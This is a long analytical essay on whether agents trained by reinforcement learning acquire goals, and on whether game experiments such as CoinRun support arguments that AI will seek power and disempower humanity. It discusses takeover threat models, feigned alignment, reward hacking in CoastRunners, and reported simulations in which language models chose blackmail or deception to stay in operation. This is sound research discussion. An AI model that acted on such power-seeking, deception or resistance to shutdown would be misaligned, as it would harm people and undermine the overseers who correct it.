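Brown and Young asked whether one could predict such preferences from an agent's training. Their mazes are fairly open eight-by-eight grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. They trained 12 agents on one target each, such as a red cross, and then trained eight copies of each agent on a second target, which gave 108 agents in total. In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a target.

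Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between two objects. To find out if they did, the researchers used the Elo system, which chess players know from their rankings. Each object gets one score per agent. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted chance that the agent prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a 76% chance. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. That average covers nearly 300 agents, including 190 that had trained with a distracting object in some of their mazes. It excludes near-ties, in which the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

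Earlier training also affected the scores. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned little about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent had a stronger preference for red than before but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

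### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built a small model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. The agents' networks have 4.8 million weights, but the model keeps track of only ten numbers. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the two that apply to it. The model predicts that an agent alone with an object will go for it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). It then imitates training by adjusting the numbers, step by step, in the direction that increases

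p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The second term, the entropy, is largest when p is ½, and it keeps the values from growing without limit. The adjustment stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ, which is 2 if τ is 0.5.

Suppose all the values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is now already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross.

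| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These sums reproduce what the real agents did. After the second stage, diamonds keep their value, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have alone. As the researchers also observed, training order matters only when the targets share a feature. In the second row, the red diamond ends up worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so this simplified agent would prefer its old target to the one it had just trained on.

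In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 constants, which are the same for every agent. The researchers measured its errors with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard score for predicted probabilities that is 0 when predictions are perfect.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
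| Same type of model, but only the last target counts | 0.204 |
| Same type of model, but the order of the targets is ignored | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best value for each colour and shape, fitted to each agent | 0.125 |
| Best score for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.092 |

The model predicts well for its size. A version fitted only to agents with one target also predicted the choices of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 when every choice is assumed equally likely. Earlier targets clearly matter, but their order matters little overall, since ignoring it hardly increases the error.

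Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, which is the main source of uncertainty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of these agents would have had different preferences if trained again with another seed. The patterns across many agents are therefore more reliable than the preferences of any one agent.

### Whether coherent preferences show goals

A simple mechanism can guarantee coherent choices, meaning choices that fit one stable set of preferences, without representing any outcome. Coherence alone therefore does not show that an agent has goals, though it is often taken as a sign of them. Suppose a network detects colours and shapes, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results for each object and moves towards the object with the larger total. If A's total is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's is larger than C's, so a network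 that chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C.

The errors in the last table suggest that the agents' preferences are mostly sums of preferences for features. Giving every object its own score reduces the error by 0.276 compared with giving all objects equal chances. Scoring only the individual colours and shapes reduces it by 0.243, which is 88% as much. The other 12% may come from preferences for particular combinations of colour and shape, or from other effects that a sum misses.

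A person may choose flats by adding up points for light, quiet and rent, and still have the goal of living in a good flat. Additive scores therefore aren't evidence against goals, but they mean that orderly choices aren't evidence for goals either. The evidence has to come from how the agent gets to the object it chooses. Brown and Young's agents do find their way round walls, but few routes in such open mazes require a long detour, and the scores are averages over random positions. One could sort the same episodes by route length. If an agent's preference for an object declined with the number of steps and didn't depend on the straight-line distance, the agent would be weighing outcomes against the steps needed to reach them. If the preference depended on how close the object looked on the screen, fixed weights on visible features would be the better description.

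Even so, this is the best experimental result for the predictive view. Twenty-four scores per agent summarize its behaviour in 276 kinds of maze that were absent from its training, and most of its preferences follow from what it trained on. A supporter of the heuristics view can accept this and still argue that an agent which pursues blue things, diamonds and crosses after two rounds of training has no single goal. The result also partly answers the complaint that nobody can say how finely to specify a goal. Because colour and shape varied independently in the tests, the researchers could measure how much each one counted, though only for the features they had thought to vary.

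### Limits that hold even for rational agents

All the tests so far observe what an agent does after something has changed. Predicting this from its behaviour in training alone is harder. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer can infer under generous assumptions. Their agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. The agent always takes the decision it expects to turn out best. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the results. The agent counts as weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision.

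In their running example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, and 40% are at the first. At that level, everyone recovers with A and half recover with B. All patients then start taking another drug that brings them to the first level. It may seem obvious that the system will choose A.

But nobody has observed how the other 60% respond to the treatments once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The 40% whose responses are known contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's advantage in the overall recovery rate. The others may contribute anything between −0.6 and 0.6, depending on hidden differences between patients, so A's total advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. A system with perfectly accurate beliefs about its training environment could consider either treatment better, so the observer can't rule out either possibility.

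In the simplest case, their condition for ruling out the worse decision comes down to

p · g > 1 − p,

where p is the share of training cases that were already in the new condition and g is the other decision's advantage in those cases. If 80% of patients had been at the first level, the observer could have ruled out B, since 0.8 × 0.5 is more than 0.2. As g can't be larger than 1, p must always be more than one half. The condition is this strict because it allows for hidden factors of any kind. Observers can do better if they have seen the agent learn in several environments or have reason to exclude some of the hidden factors. They do worse if the agent knows only that something has changed and the observer doesn't know what it takes the change to be. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can then be ruled out.

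In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was never in the middle, so p is 0 for that situation. Even if we knew that the agent maximized the game's reward, we couldn't have predicted from its training runs that it would stop at a moved coin, because it might have believed that the reward came from reaching the end of the level.

So far the observer has known what the agent wants. In goal misgeneralization the observer no longer knows this, because the agent may pursue a proxy. Bellot and colleagues show that without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the observer can infer nothing from behaviour in training about decisions after the change. It helps a little to assume that a result that is good by the intended measure is also good by the proxy at least 90% of the time. A's advantage in the medical example can then be no lower than −0.64, whereas without the assumption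 it could be −1, the lowest possible value.

These limits don't contradict Brown and Young's successful predictions, which used behaviour in the new mazes rather than one agent's training behaviour. They fitted an agent's scores to three quarters of its choices in those mazes, and the constants of their model to the choices many other agents made there. Bellot and colleagues conclude from the limits that researchers need to find out what world model an agent has learned. That supports looking inside the network, whichever definition of a goal one prefers.

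## What the argument about future agents needs from the word "goal"

Researchers who worry about future AI cite the CoinRun experiment in an argument about systems far more capable than any game-playing agent. They argue that training can give an AI system a goal its designers did not intend, and that power helps to achieve almost any goal, so a capable enough system with an unintended goal would try to take control from people. This argument works only if the goals that training produces are also the kind that lead a system to seek power.

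### From present failures to future ones

The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended this argument in two papers. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues that some existing systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue the goals their designers want them to. He uses a deliberately minimal notion of a goal, in line with Dennett's. A system has a goal if attributing that goal is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. He adds that this is typically true when a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs it.

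One of his main examples is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could score more by circling endlessly than by finishing the race, even though it kept crashing into a wall and another boat. His other main example is ChatGPT as of January 2023, which confidently stated falsehoods and could be coaxed by users into racist remarks.

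Dung gives several reasons to think that these systems had the wrong goals and did not merely lack ability. The intended behavior was no harder than what the systems did. A less capable agent might have raced properly because it would never have found the loop. Small changes to a prompt often improve a language model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

The first of these reasons applies to CoinRun only if the network can detect a coin in the middle of a level, which is uncertain. The comparison with less capable agents gives no support in CoinRun, since a policy of random rightward moves got the coin slightly less often than the trained agent did.

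Dung concludes that misalignment is hard to predict and fix, and that machine learning produces some degree of it by default. He expects several of these problems to get worse as systems improve, because more capable systems will find more ways to exploit a flawed reward function and people will find it harder to check their work. A system that understands its own situation might also pretend to be aligned until it is powerful enough to stop. But he also notes that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives companies a reason not to deploy them, and that more capable systems may generalize better from human feedback.

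The 2023 paper mostly sets goal misgeneralization aside. CoinRun comes in through Dung's second paper, from 2024, which lays out the whole argument in five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
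4. If someone builds a misaligned version, someone will build one that tries to disempower humanity.
5. If such an AI tries to disempower humanity, it will succeed.

Disempowerment means humanity can no longer determine its own future, and extinction is one form of it. The last premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed by trying. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

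Dung cites Langosco and colleagues to support the premise that someone will build misaligned AI. Their experiments show that a system can pursue the intended goal in one context but not in another. He also argues that human values are too complex to write down in full, and that developers would get only one attempt with a system they could not switch off. Many organizations may eventually be able to build such systems, and a single failure by any of them would make the premise true.

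The premise that such an AI would try to disempower humanity depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Dung points out that humans reduced the number of gorillas while pursuing other things, such as space to live, without ever having that reduction as a final goal. In the same way, an AI that optimizes for some goal would try to disempower humanity if it believed that it could, that doing so would help achieve the goal, and that it would lose little by trying.

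### What "goal" has to mean at each step

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that statements of instrumental convergence often combine. Even if power would improve the chances of achieving most goals, it doesn't follow that agents with those goals would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

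The table puts these claims after the one that the games are supposed to establish.

| Claim | What "goal" has to mean | Evidence from CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave an agent an unintended goal | An outcome that predicts what the agent does after a distribution shift | Good |
| Power would help to achieve most goals | Any ranking of outcomes, even one that no agent has | None needed |
| A capable agent will seek power in order to achieve its goal | An outcome that guides the agent's choice of actions, including actions that training never rewarded | Very little |
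| It will do so even at the cost of disempowering humanity | A goal that outweighs everything else the agent values, and for which long-term power is worth the effort | None |

A goal can meet the requirement in the third row and still give an agent no reason to take over the world. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not use the time to acquire resources for playing better chess. A CoinRun level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so even an agent that planned carefully to reach the end of the level would have no use for anything that helped only after the level ended.

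The gate in the corridor is about the simplest possible test of whether an agent seeks the means to a goal. An agent that steps left onto the switch does so only because the switch opens the gate. In the larger argument, future agents would seek power for the same kind of reason, because it helps them reach their goals.

Keys and Chests is poor evidence that an agent reasons about resources as a means to a goal, although its agent may appear to hoard them. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests, and reasoned correctly, would have stopped collecting keys once it had one for every chest.

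Formal work on power-seeking explicitly assumes the stronger notion of a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of instrumental convergence for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number to every possible outcome and always chooses the plan with the highest probability-weighted average. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". It allows the agent to have any preferences over outcomes, but requires it to act on them consistently. Langosco and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether their agents meet this standard, and the maze agent, whose choices between cheese and corner depended on straight-line distances, did not behave like a simple maximizer.

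### The charge of equivocation

Someone could object that the use of CoinRun equivocates on the word "goal", using it in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next, so that the conclusion only appears to follow. The CoinRun agent has a goal in the thin sense that a goal predicts its route. An agent will seek power if it has a goal in the thick sense that it chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to. Showing that an agent has a goal in the thin sense doesn't yet show that it has one in the thick sense.

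Grace makes a closely related criticism of the general case for AI risk, though she doesn't discuss CoinRun. She argues that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that the kind that training or commercial pressure favours may not be the kind that leads a system to seek control of everything. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't work out how to tidy one, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of doing so or to manage in unfamiliar circumstances. In 2022, she guessed that machine learning produced systems closer to this machine than to a utility maximizer.

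Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). A similar dispute concerns the word "intelligence". According to Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument for AI risk needs general intelligence in one premise and a narrower, instrumental kind in another. Häggström disagreed, and Dung broadly accepts his reply.

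Dung's notion of a goal is minimal enough to invite the charge of equivocation. In a footnote, he considers an image classifier that systematically and skilfully mislabels every picture, and says that one might informally call this misalignment. But this gives no reason to expect the classifier to resist being switched off. When Dung argues that AI would seek power, however, he makes the separate assumption that the AI would be a powerful optimizer, and with it the argument no longer equivocates. That assumption needs support from something other than an agent running past a coin.

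Other researchers now cite the games for much stronger conclusions than the original experiments support. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose that capable models can acquire "internal goal structures" that differ from what their developers specified. They call goal misgeneralization studies the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" and describe CoinRun, the maze with cheese in the corner, and Keys and Chests. But these experiments mainly recorded behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues said that they had not demonstrated an internal optimizer. Pierucci and colleagues therefore move from a thin notion of a goal to a thick one without evidence for what the thick one adds.

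Even Thorstad, who rejects the argument for catastrophic power-seeking, grants that a simple agent may "develop the intrinsic goal of collecting keys". He reports that the agent collected keys and ignored chests, but it also opened chests, leaving only the last one until it had gathered all the keys. He objects that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe, and that many of the cases depend on very simple systems. He doesn't object that the experiment fails to establish an intrinsic goal.

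*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reported that researchers had not defined goal-directedness well, which made the evidence for it hard to review. Three years later, writers on both sides of the debate still describe the game-playing agents as having goals without saying which notion of a goal they mean.

### Whether reward determines the goal

Dung's reason for expecting powerful optimizers conflicts with the CoinRun result. He writes in a 2023 paper that in a reinforcement learning agent, "the reward function determines the system's goals". But the CoinRun agent's reward came only from the coin, and the agent ran past it. The claim does seem to fit CoastRunners, where the agent got a high score and lost the race.

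The remark could be a harmless simplification in a paper that mostly sets goal misgeneralization aside, but the argument of the 2024 paper depends on the same idea. There, Dung considers the objection that human motivation is a messy mixture of drives, many of which would hold a person back from seizing power, and that an AI's motivation might be similar. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection. It criticizes instrumental-convergence scenarios for assuming an agent with one overriding goal and argues that truly intelligent agents must be more flexible.

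Dung replies that reinforcement learning seems to separate final goals from instrumental ones, because the reward function specifies the final goal and the system learns to seek whatever is useful for it. Methods like today's may therefore produce strict optimizers. He is very uncertain about this, and adds that instrumental convergence might prevail even in a messy mind.

The 2024 paper cites Langosco and colleagues to show that an AI's goals can differ from what its designers wanted, then supports its argument about power-seeking with a claim that their experiment contradicts. If reward determined the agent's final goal, the CoinRun agent would have gone for the coin. Dung could say instead that reward is one of several influences on what a system learns. That is compatible with the CoinRun result, but it gives no reason to expect a single final goal. An agent shaped by reward, by the layout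 of its levels and by which features are easy to learn might well end up with the mixture of tendencies that the objection describes.

The CoastRunners example is also inconclusive. Dung describes no test of the agent on a different course, so the agent's circling is consistent with both a goal of maximizing the score and a habit of turning at that spot. One could test this by moving the targets and seeing whether the agent looks for a new loop.

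### The argument under each view of goals

If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the CoinRun agent has an unintended goal and the first row of the table holds. People who hold this view also have a good reply to the charge of equivocation. If a certain goal best predicts what a powerful system does, and gaining power is the best way to achieve that goal, then the system can be predicted to seek power. On this reply, the argument needs a more capable system, but not a more demanding definition of a goal.

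The reply is right about any system whose goal still predicts its behaviour when it has to find new means. But a goal can predict behaviour well in some situations and fail in others. The blog post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out each move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table. At first, "It wants to win" predicts both programs equally well. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone, so the goal no longer predicts its behaviour.

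AlphaGo's policy network is a similar case. "It wants to win at go" predicts its moves well, but only on the board. Nobody expects the network to stop an engineer from switching off the computer. "Get as far right as possible" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour in new levels, but the actions that training rewarded still work in those levels. Power-seeking would be a new kind of action in a new kind of situation, so the agent's record in CoinRun doesn't show whether the prediction would extend that far.

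*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* also distinguishes two reasons why a goal may be our best way of predicting a system. The system may reliably pursue that goal, or we may know too little about the system to predict it in any other way. For example, many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by supposing that it wants something, but this doesn't make the laptop dangerous. We can reasonably infer that a system will seek power only if the goal predicts its behaviour accurately.

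If the agent only follows learned heuristics, the games contain no unintended goal, and the argument in its usual form lacks its starting premise. Training might still lead to power-seeking in two ways. Harder tasks might produce systems that plan, as Alex Turner expects of intelligent agents. Or a system might gather resources out of habit, much as the agent in Keys and Chests gathered keys. If money or computing power had been useful in thousands of its training tasks, it might keep acquiring them when it no longer needed them. It could do this without reasoning about means and ends, but a habit would probably be easier to stop than a plan, because it wouldn't adapt when people interfered.

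The internal view makes the step to power-seeking most plausible, because a system that represents an outcome and searches for actions that lead to it can find useful means that training never rewarded. But on this view the games offer the argument the least support. The argument requires a system that plans towards an unintended goal, whereas the Sokoban agent plans towards the intended one and the CoinRun agent shows few signs of having an internal goal. The mouse that runs to the top right corner of the maze comes closest, but training always rewarded it for finding routes through mazes, and researchers have found no clear representation of the corner inside the network.

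If there is no objective fact about an agent's goal, a sceptic and a believer can both be right about CoinRun, each relative to their own model. They could avoid the dispute by asking whether a future system will act to reduce people's control over it, and in which circumstances, instead of whether it will have dangerous goals. The question about control has an answer because it is about behaviour. But "power is useful for most goals" is then a reason to expect such behaviour only if someone also shows that the system acts like an agent with goals.

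Theories that define goals by training history give the strangest result. On Ruth Millikan's theory of what mental states represent, the CoinRun agent has the coin as its goal but fails to get it. By Dung's definition, the agent would then not be misaligned, and the experiment would not support the premise that someone will build misaligned AI.

### Separate support for power-seeking

Defenders of the argument can also stop using CoinRun to support power-seeking and look for other evidence, for example in how companies build AI systems. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a user states an objective in words, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. He expects developers to keep making systems more agentic because systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. Designers build such systems to relate means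 to ends, so nobody has to infer from the systems' behaviour whether they do.

Pierucci and colleagues also cite some experimental evidence from simulations in which language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked as agents inside a company. The models often chose blackmail or deception when these seemed useful for achieving an objective or staying in operation, even while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. This behavior is much closer to instrumental reasoning than anything in the games.

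The simulations also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive. He takes this as a sign that systems with broad knowledge are less likely to misgeneralize so crudely. But a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it, as happened in the simulations. Dung makes the same point about ethics, noting that a highly intelligent AI might write excellent papers on moral philosophy and not act on them.

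This evidence supports a different part of the argument than CoinRun does. Language agents can pursue an objective by finding new means, but somebody usually gave them that objective. In CoinRun, training produced something nobody had asked for, but there is little sign that the agent could find new means to it. Anyone who combines the two cases still has to show that one system could have both properties. This seems possible, and nothing in the experiments rules it out, but it is a prediction that the games do not demonstrate.

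Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal result of having goals. In the best-known of these theorems, from 2021, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a fixed set of states, each with its own reward. In a simplified case, the agent can shut itself down for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. Suppose that shutdown, A and B have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so a patient agent would choose the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, it is optimal to keep more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

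Thorstad raises three objections. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument needs agents that disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would have the same reason to keep its options open.

His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has five states and the room still has two, the best of the seven will be in Dreamland in five sevenths of the possible rankings. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now go there, and engineers could make AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. The natural response is that an intelligent agent would see that the five states are nearly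 the same and value them about equally. But then we can infer little about an agent's choice from the number of states on each side, and the original result depended on that number.

Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn nothing about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values, because it acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. He made a related complaint in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that such theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers and the choices they make.

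The game experiments support this last objection. If training distributed goals at random, CoinRun agents would have gone to many different places instead of always going to the end of the level. Even the colour and shape preferences that varied with the seed were mostly for features that had accompanied reward. Training can therefore produce unintended goals, but it tends to favour some over others, so we can't work out the probability of a dangerous goal by counting all the goals a system might have. Even a favoured goal such as "as far right as possible" might be disastrous in a different environment.

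Tarsney avoids some of these problems with a more general framework in which an agent makes a series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. He asks what an agent would probably do if its values were drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. He concludes that the thesis of power-seeking contains "at least an element of truth". However, without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. So it may matter most for the systems that worry Dung, provided they are expected utility maximizers.

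### A conclusion that does not depend on the word

The case for citing CoinRun is much stronger if the experiment has a smaller job. It need not show that the agent has a goal. It may only need to show that good performance in training does not determine what a system will do later. The argument would then run as follows:

1. A system can perform well in training and remain competent in new situations, but do something there that its designers did not want.
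2. Powerful AI systems will face situations that their training did not cover.
3. Good performance in training is therefore not enough to show that such systems will do what their designers want.

This first step is compatible with all four views because it describes only behaviour and the designers' wishes. The CoinRun replications and the colour experiments support it, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem on ambiguous training environments shows that such cases are possible in general.

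Thorstad's best reply to this version is that capable systems train on a far wider range of situations, so surprises are less likely. The game experiments partly support him, since modestly varying the coin's position was enough to prevent the failure. But variety helps only if it separates what the designers want from whatever usually accompanies it. Training on a hundred thousand CoinRun levels didn't separate reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

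The conclusion is weaker than Dung's but still matters in practice. It gives developers a reason to vary the features that might stand in for the intended goal, and to test systems in situations where those features no longer coincide with it. It also allows that a system without goals could do serious harm if it ran something important and had a habit like that of Shah and colleagues' agent, which kept following a misleading partner.

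We can't infer from the weaker conclusion how a system would respond to an attempt to correct it. If a system follows a habit, an obstacle that the habit doesn't cover is enough to stop it. A system that chooses its actions to bring about an outcome may look for a way around the obstacle, and a more capable system is more likely to find one.

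## Whether more capable agents pursue goals more coherently

A system could be very good at many tasks without pursuing a goal that connects them. Dung's argument about future AI depends on more capable systems also being more coherent, meaning that their choices fit one stable set of preferences, because a system that pursued a different aim in every situation would be unlikely to carry out a long plan to take power.

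### Reasons to expect coherence

The AI researchers Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann predict that policies will learn broadly scoped, internally represented goals as they become more generally capable. A broadly scoped goal applies over long periods, at large scales, to many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. One of their examples is InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed instructions in French. Another is the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups, though some people now seek the approval of the whole world or of later generations.

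These examples don't show that AI systems would have goals as broad as the risk argument requires. Following instructions in French extends a goal to another language, not to longer periods or larger scales. Humans are a single case, and many people never develop ambitions that broad. An AI could also run a company competently, with plans and forecasts, and want no more power than the job requires. The better argument for broad goals is that companies would like AI systems to do scientific research or act as chief executives, so they may train systems directly on long, open-ended work.

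A second argument is about an agent that can win games it has never seen. It can't have stored heuristics for those games, so it must model each new game, work out what to aim for, and produce heuristics that serve that aim. The conclusion is that if its aims reliably lead to winning, the agent must have an internal representation of winning in general, which is a goal it keeps across situations.

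Shard theorists can reply that recognizing familiar features is enough. An agent that sees armed figures in red and blue might try shooting at the other team because that worked in earlier games. It would have an aim in each game but no overall aim across games. Animals seem to work this way. Eating, resting and escaping predators all help an animal pass on its genes, but an animal that somehow learned it could be cloned would have no reason to care, even though cloning would also pass on its genes.

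Defenders of the argument answer that if the agent finds the right aim in every new game, it makes no practical difference whether it represents "winning" or recognizes whatever leads to it. But the two can lead to different behavior in some situations, as the cloning example shows. So the argument makes it likely that a capable agent has more than a fixed rule such as "move right", and the planning found in Sokoban agents supports this. The argument doesn't show that the agent's aims in different situations form a single goal.

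### What coherence theorems leave open

The best-known argument is that incoherent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. If it starts with juice, a trader can swap the juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice, charging a cent each time. The agent ends up with juice again and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

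Results of this kind are called coherence theorems. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about an agent that chooses between gambles. If the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and meet a few other conditions, its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. People have concluded that because a highly intelligent agent would not let itself be exploited, it must be a utility maximizer and therefore dangerous.

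Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that every possible agent maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any agent maximizes a utility function that gives the highest utility to whatever the agent does at each step. The corridor agent that always presses "right" is a perfect maximizer in this sense, and so is an agent that only twitches. The theorems therefore can't rule out any behaviour, and we can't tell whether an agent will seek power just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

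The theorems allow this utility function, though it seems like a cheat because it rewards actions rather than their outcomes. Excluding it requires a separate account of what counts as a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah doesn't count "pick actions that start with the letter A" as a goal, but says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

His objection doesn't address other arguments for the same conclusion. People may build goal-directed systems on purpose, or training may produce them. Supporters of the coherence argument stress that reinforcement learning scores an agent by later outcomes, so a policy that wastes effort going in circles scores worse than one that doesn't, and training tends to remove it. This is a good argument, but it relies on how training works and hardly at all on the theorems. It also applies only to waste that lowers the agent's score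 in training. The CoinRun agent was trained on outcomes too, and its habit of moving right was efficient enough that training didn't remove it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She points out that an agent can be incoherent even when an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, because its actual preferences may still conflict. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the program really wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, and so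 do its makers, even though one could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Competitors that waste less will also have an advantage over it.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, since an agent that works for an outcome one day and against it the next achieves little. She doesn't know how strong this pressure toward coherence is, because humans have faced it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent. She adds that it may not apply directly to something that has no preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways. The heuristics view describes the CoinRun agent in those terms.

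An agent may be able to avoid exploitation without having a utility function. The blog post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves otherwise. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Rome with free breakfast to one without, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give Oslo the same value as both Rome holidays while valuing the one with breakfast more. The person could end up worse off by swapping Rome with breakfast for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without breakfast. But they can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

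The theorems therefore don't settle whether capable systems will be coherent. Several groups have tried to measure coherence in language models, which are much more capable than the game-playing agents and can be asked about almost anything.

### How fully models use their abilities

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

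(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model just to estimate the height of one block, which shows how accurately it can measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that accurately in the full task. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

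One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

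The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. This order also differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

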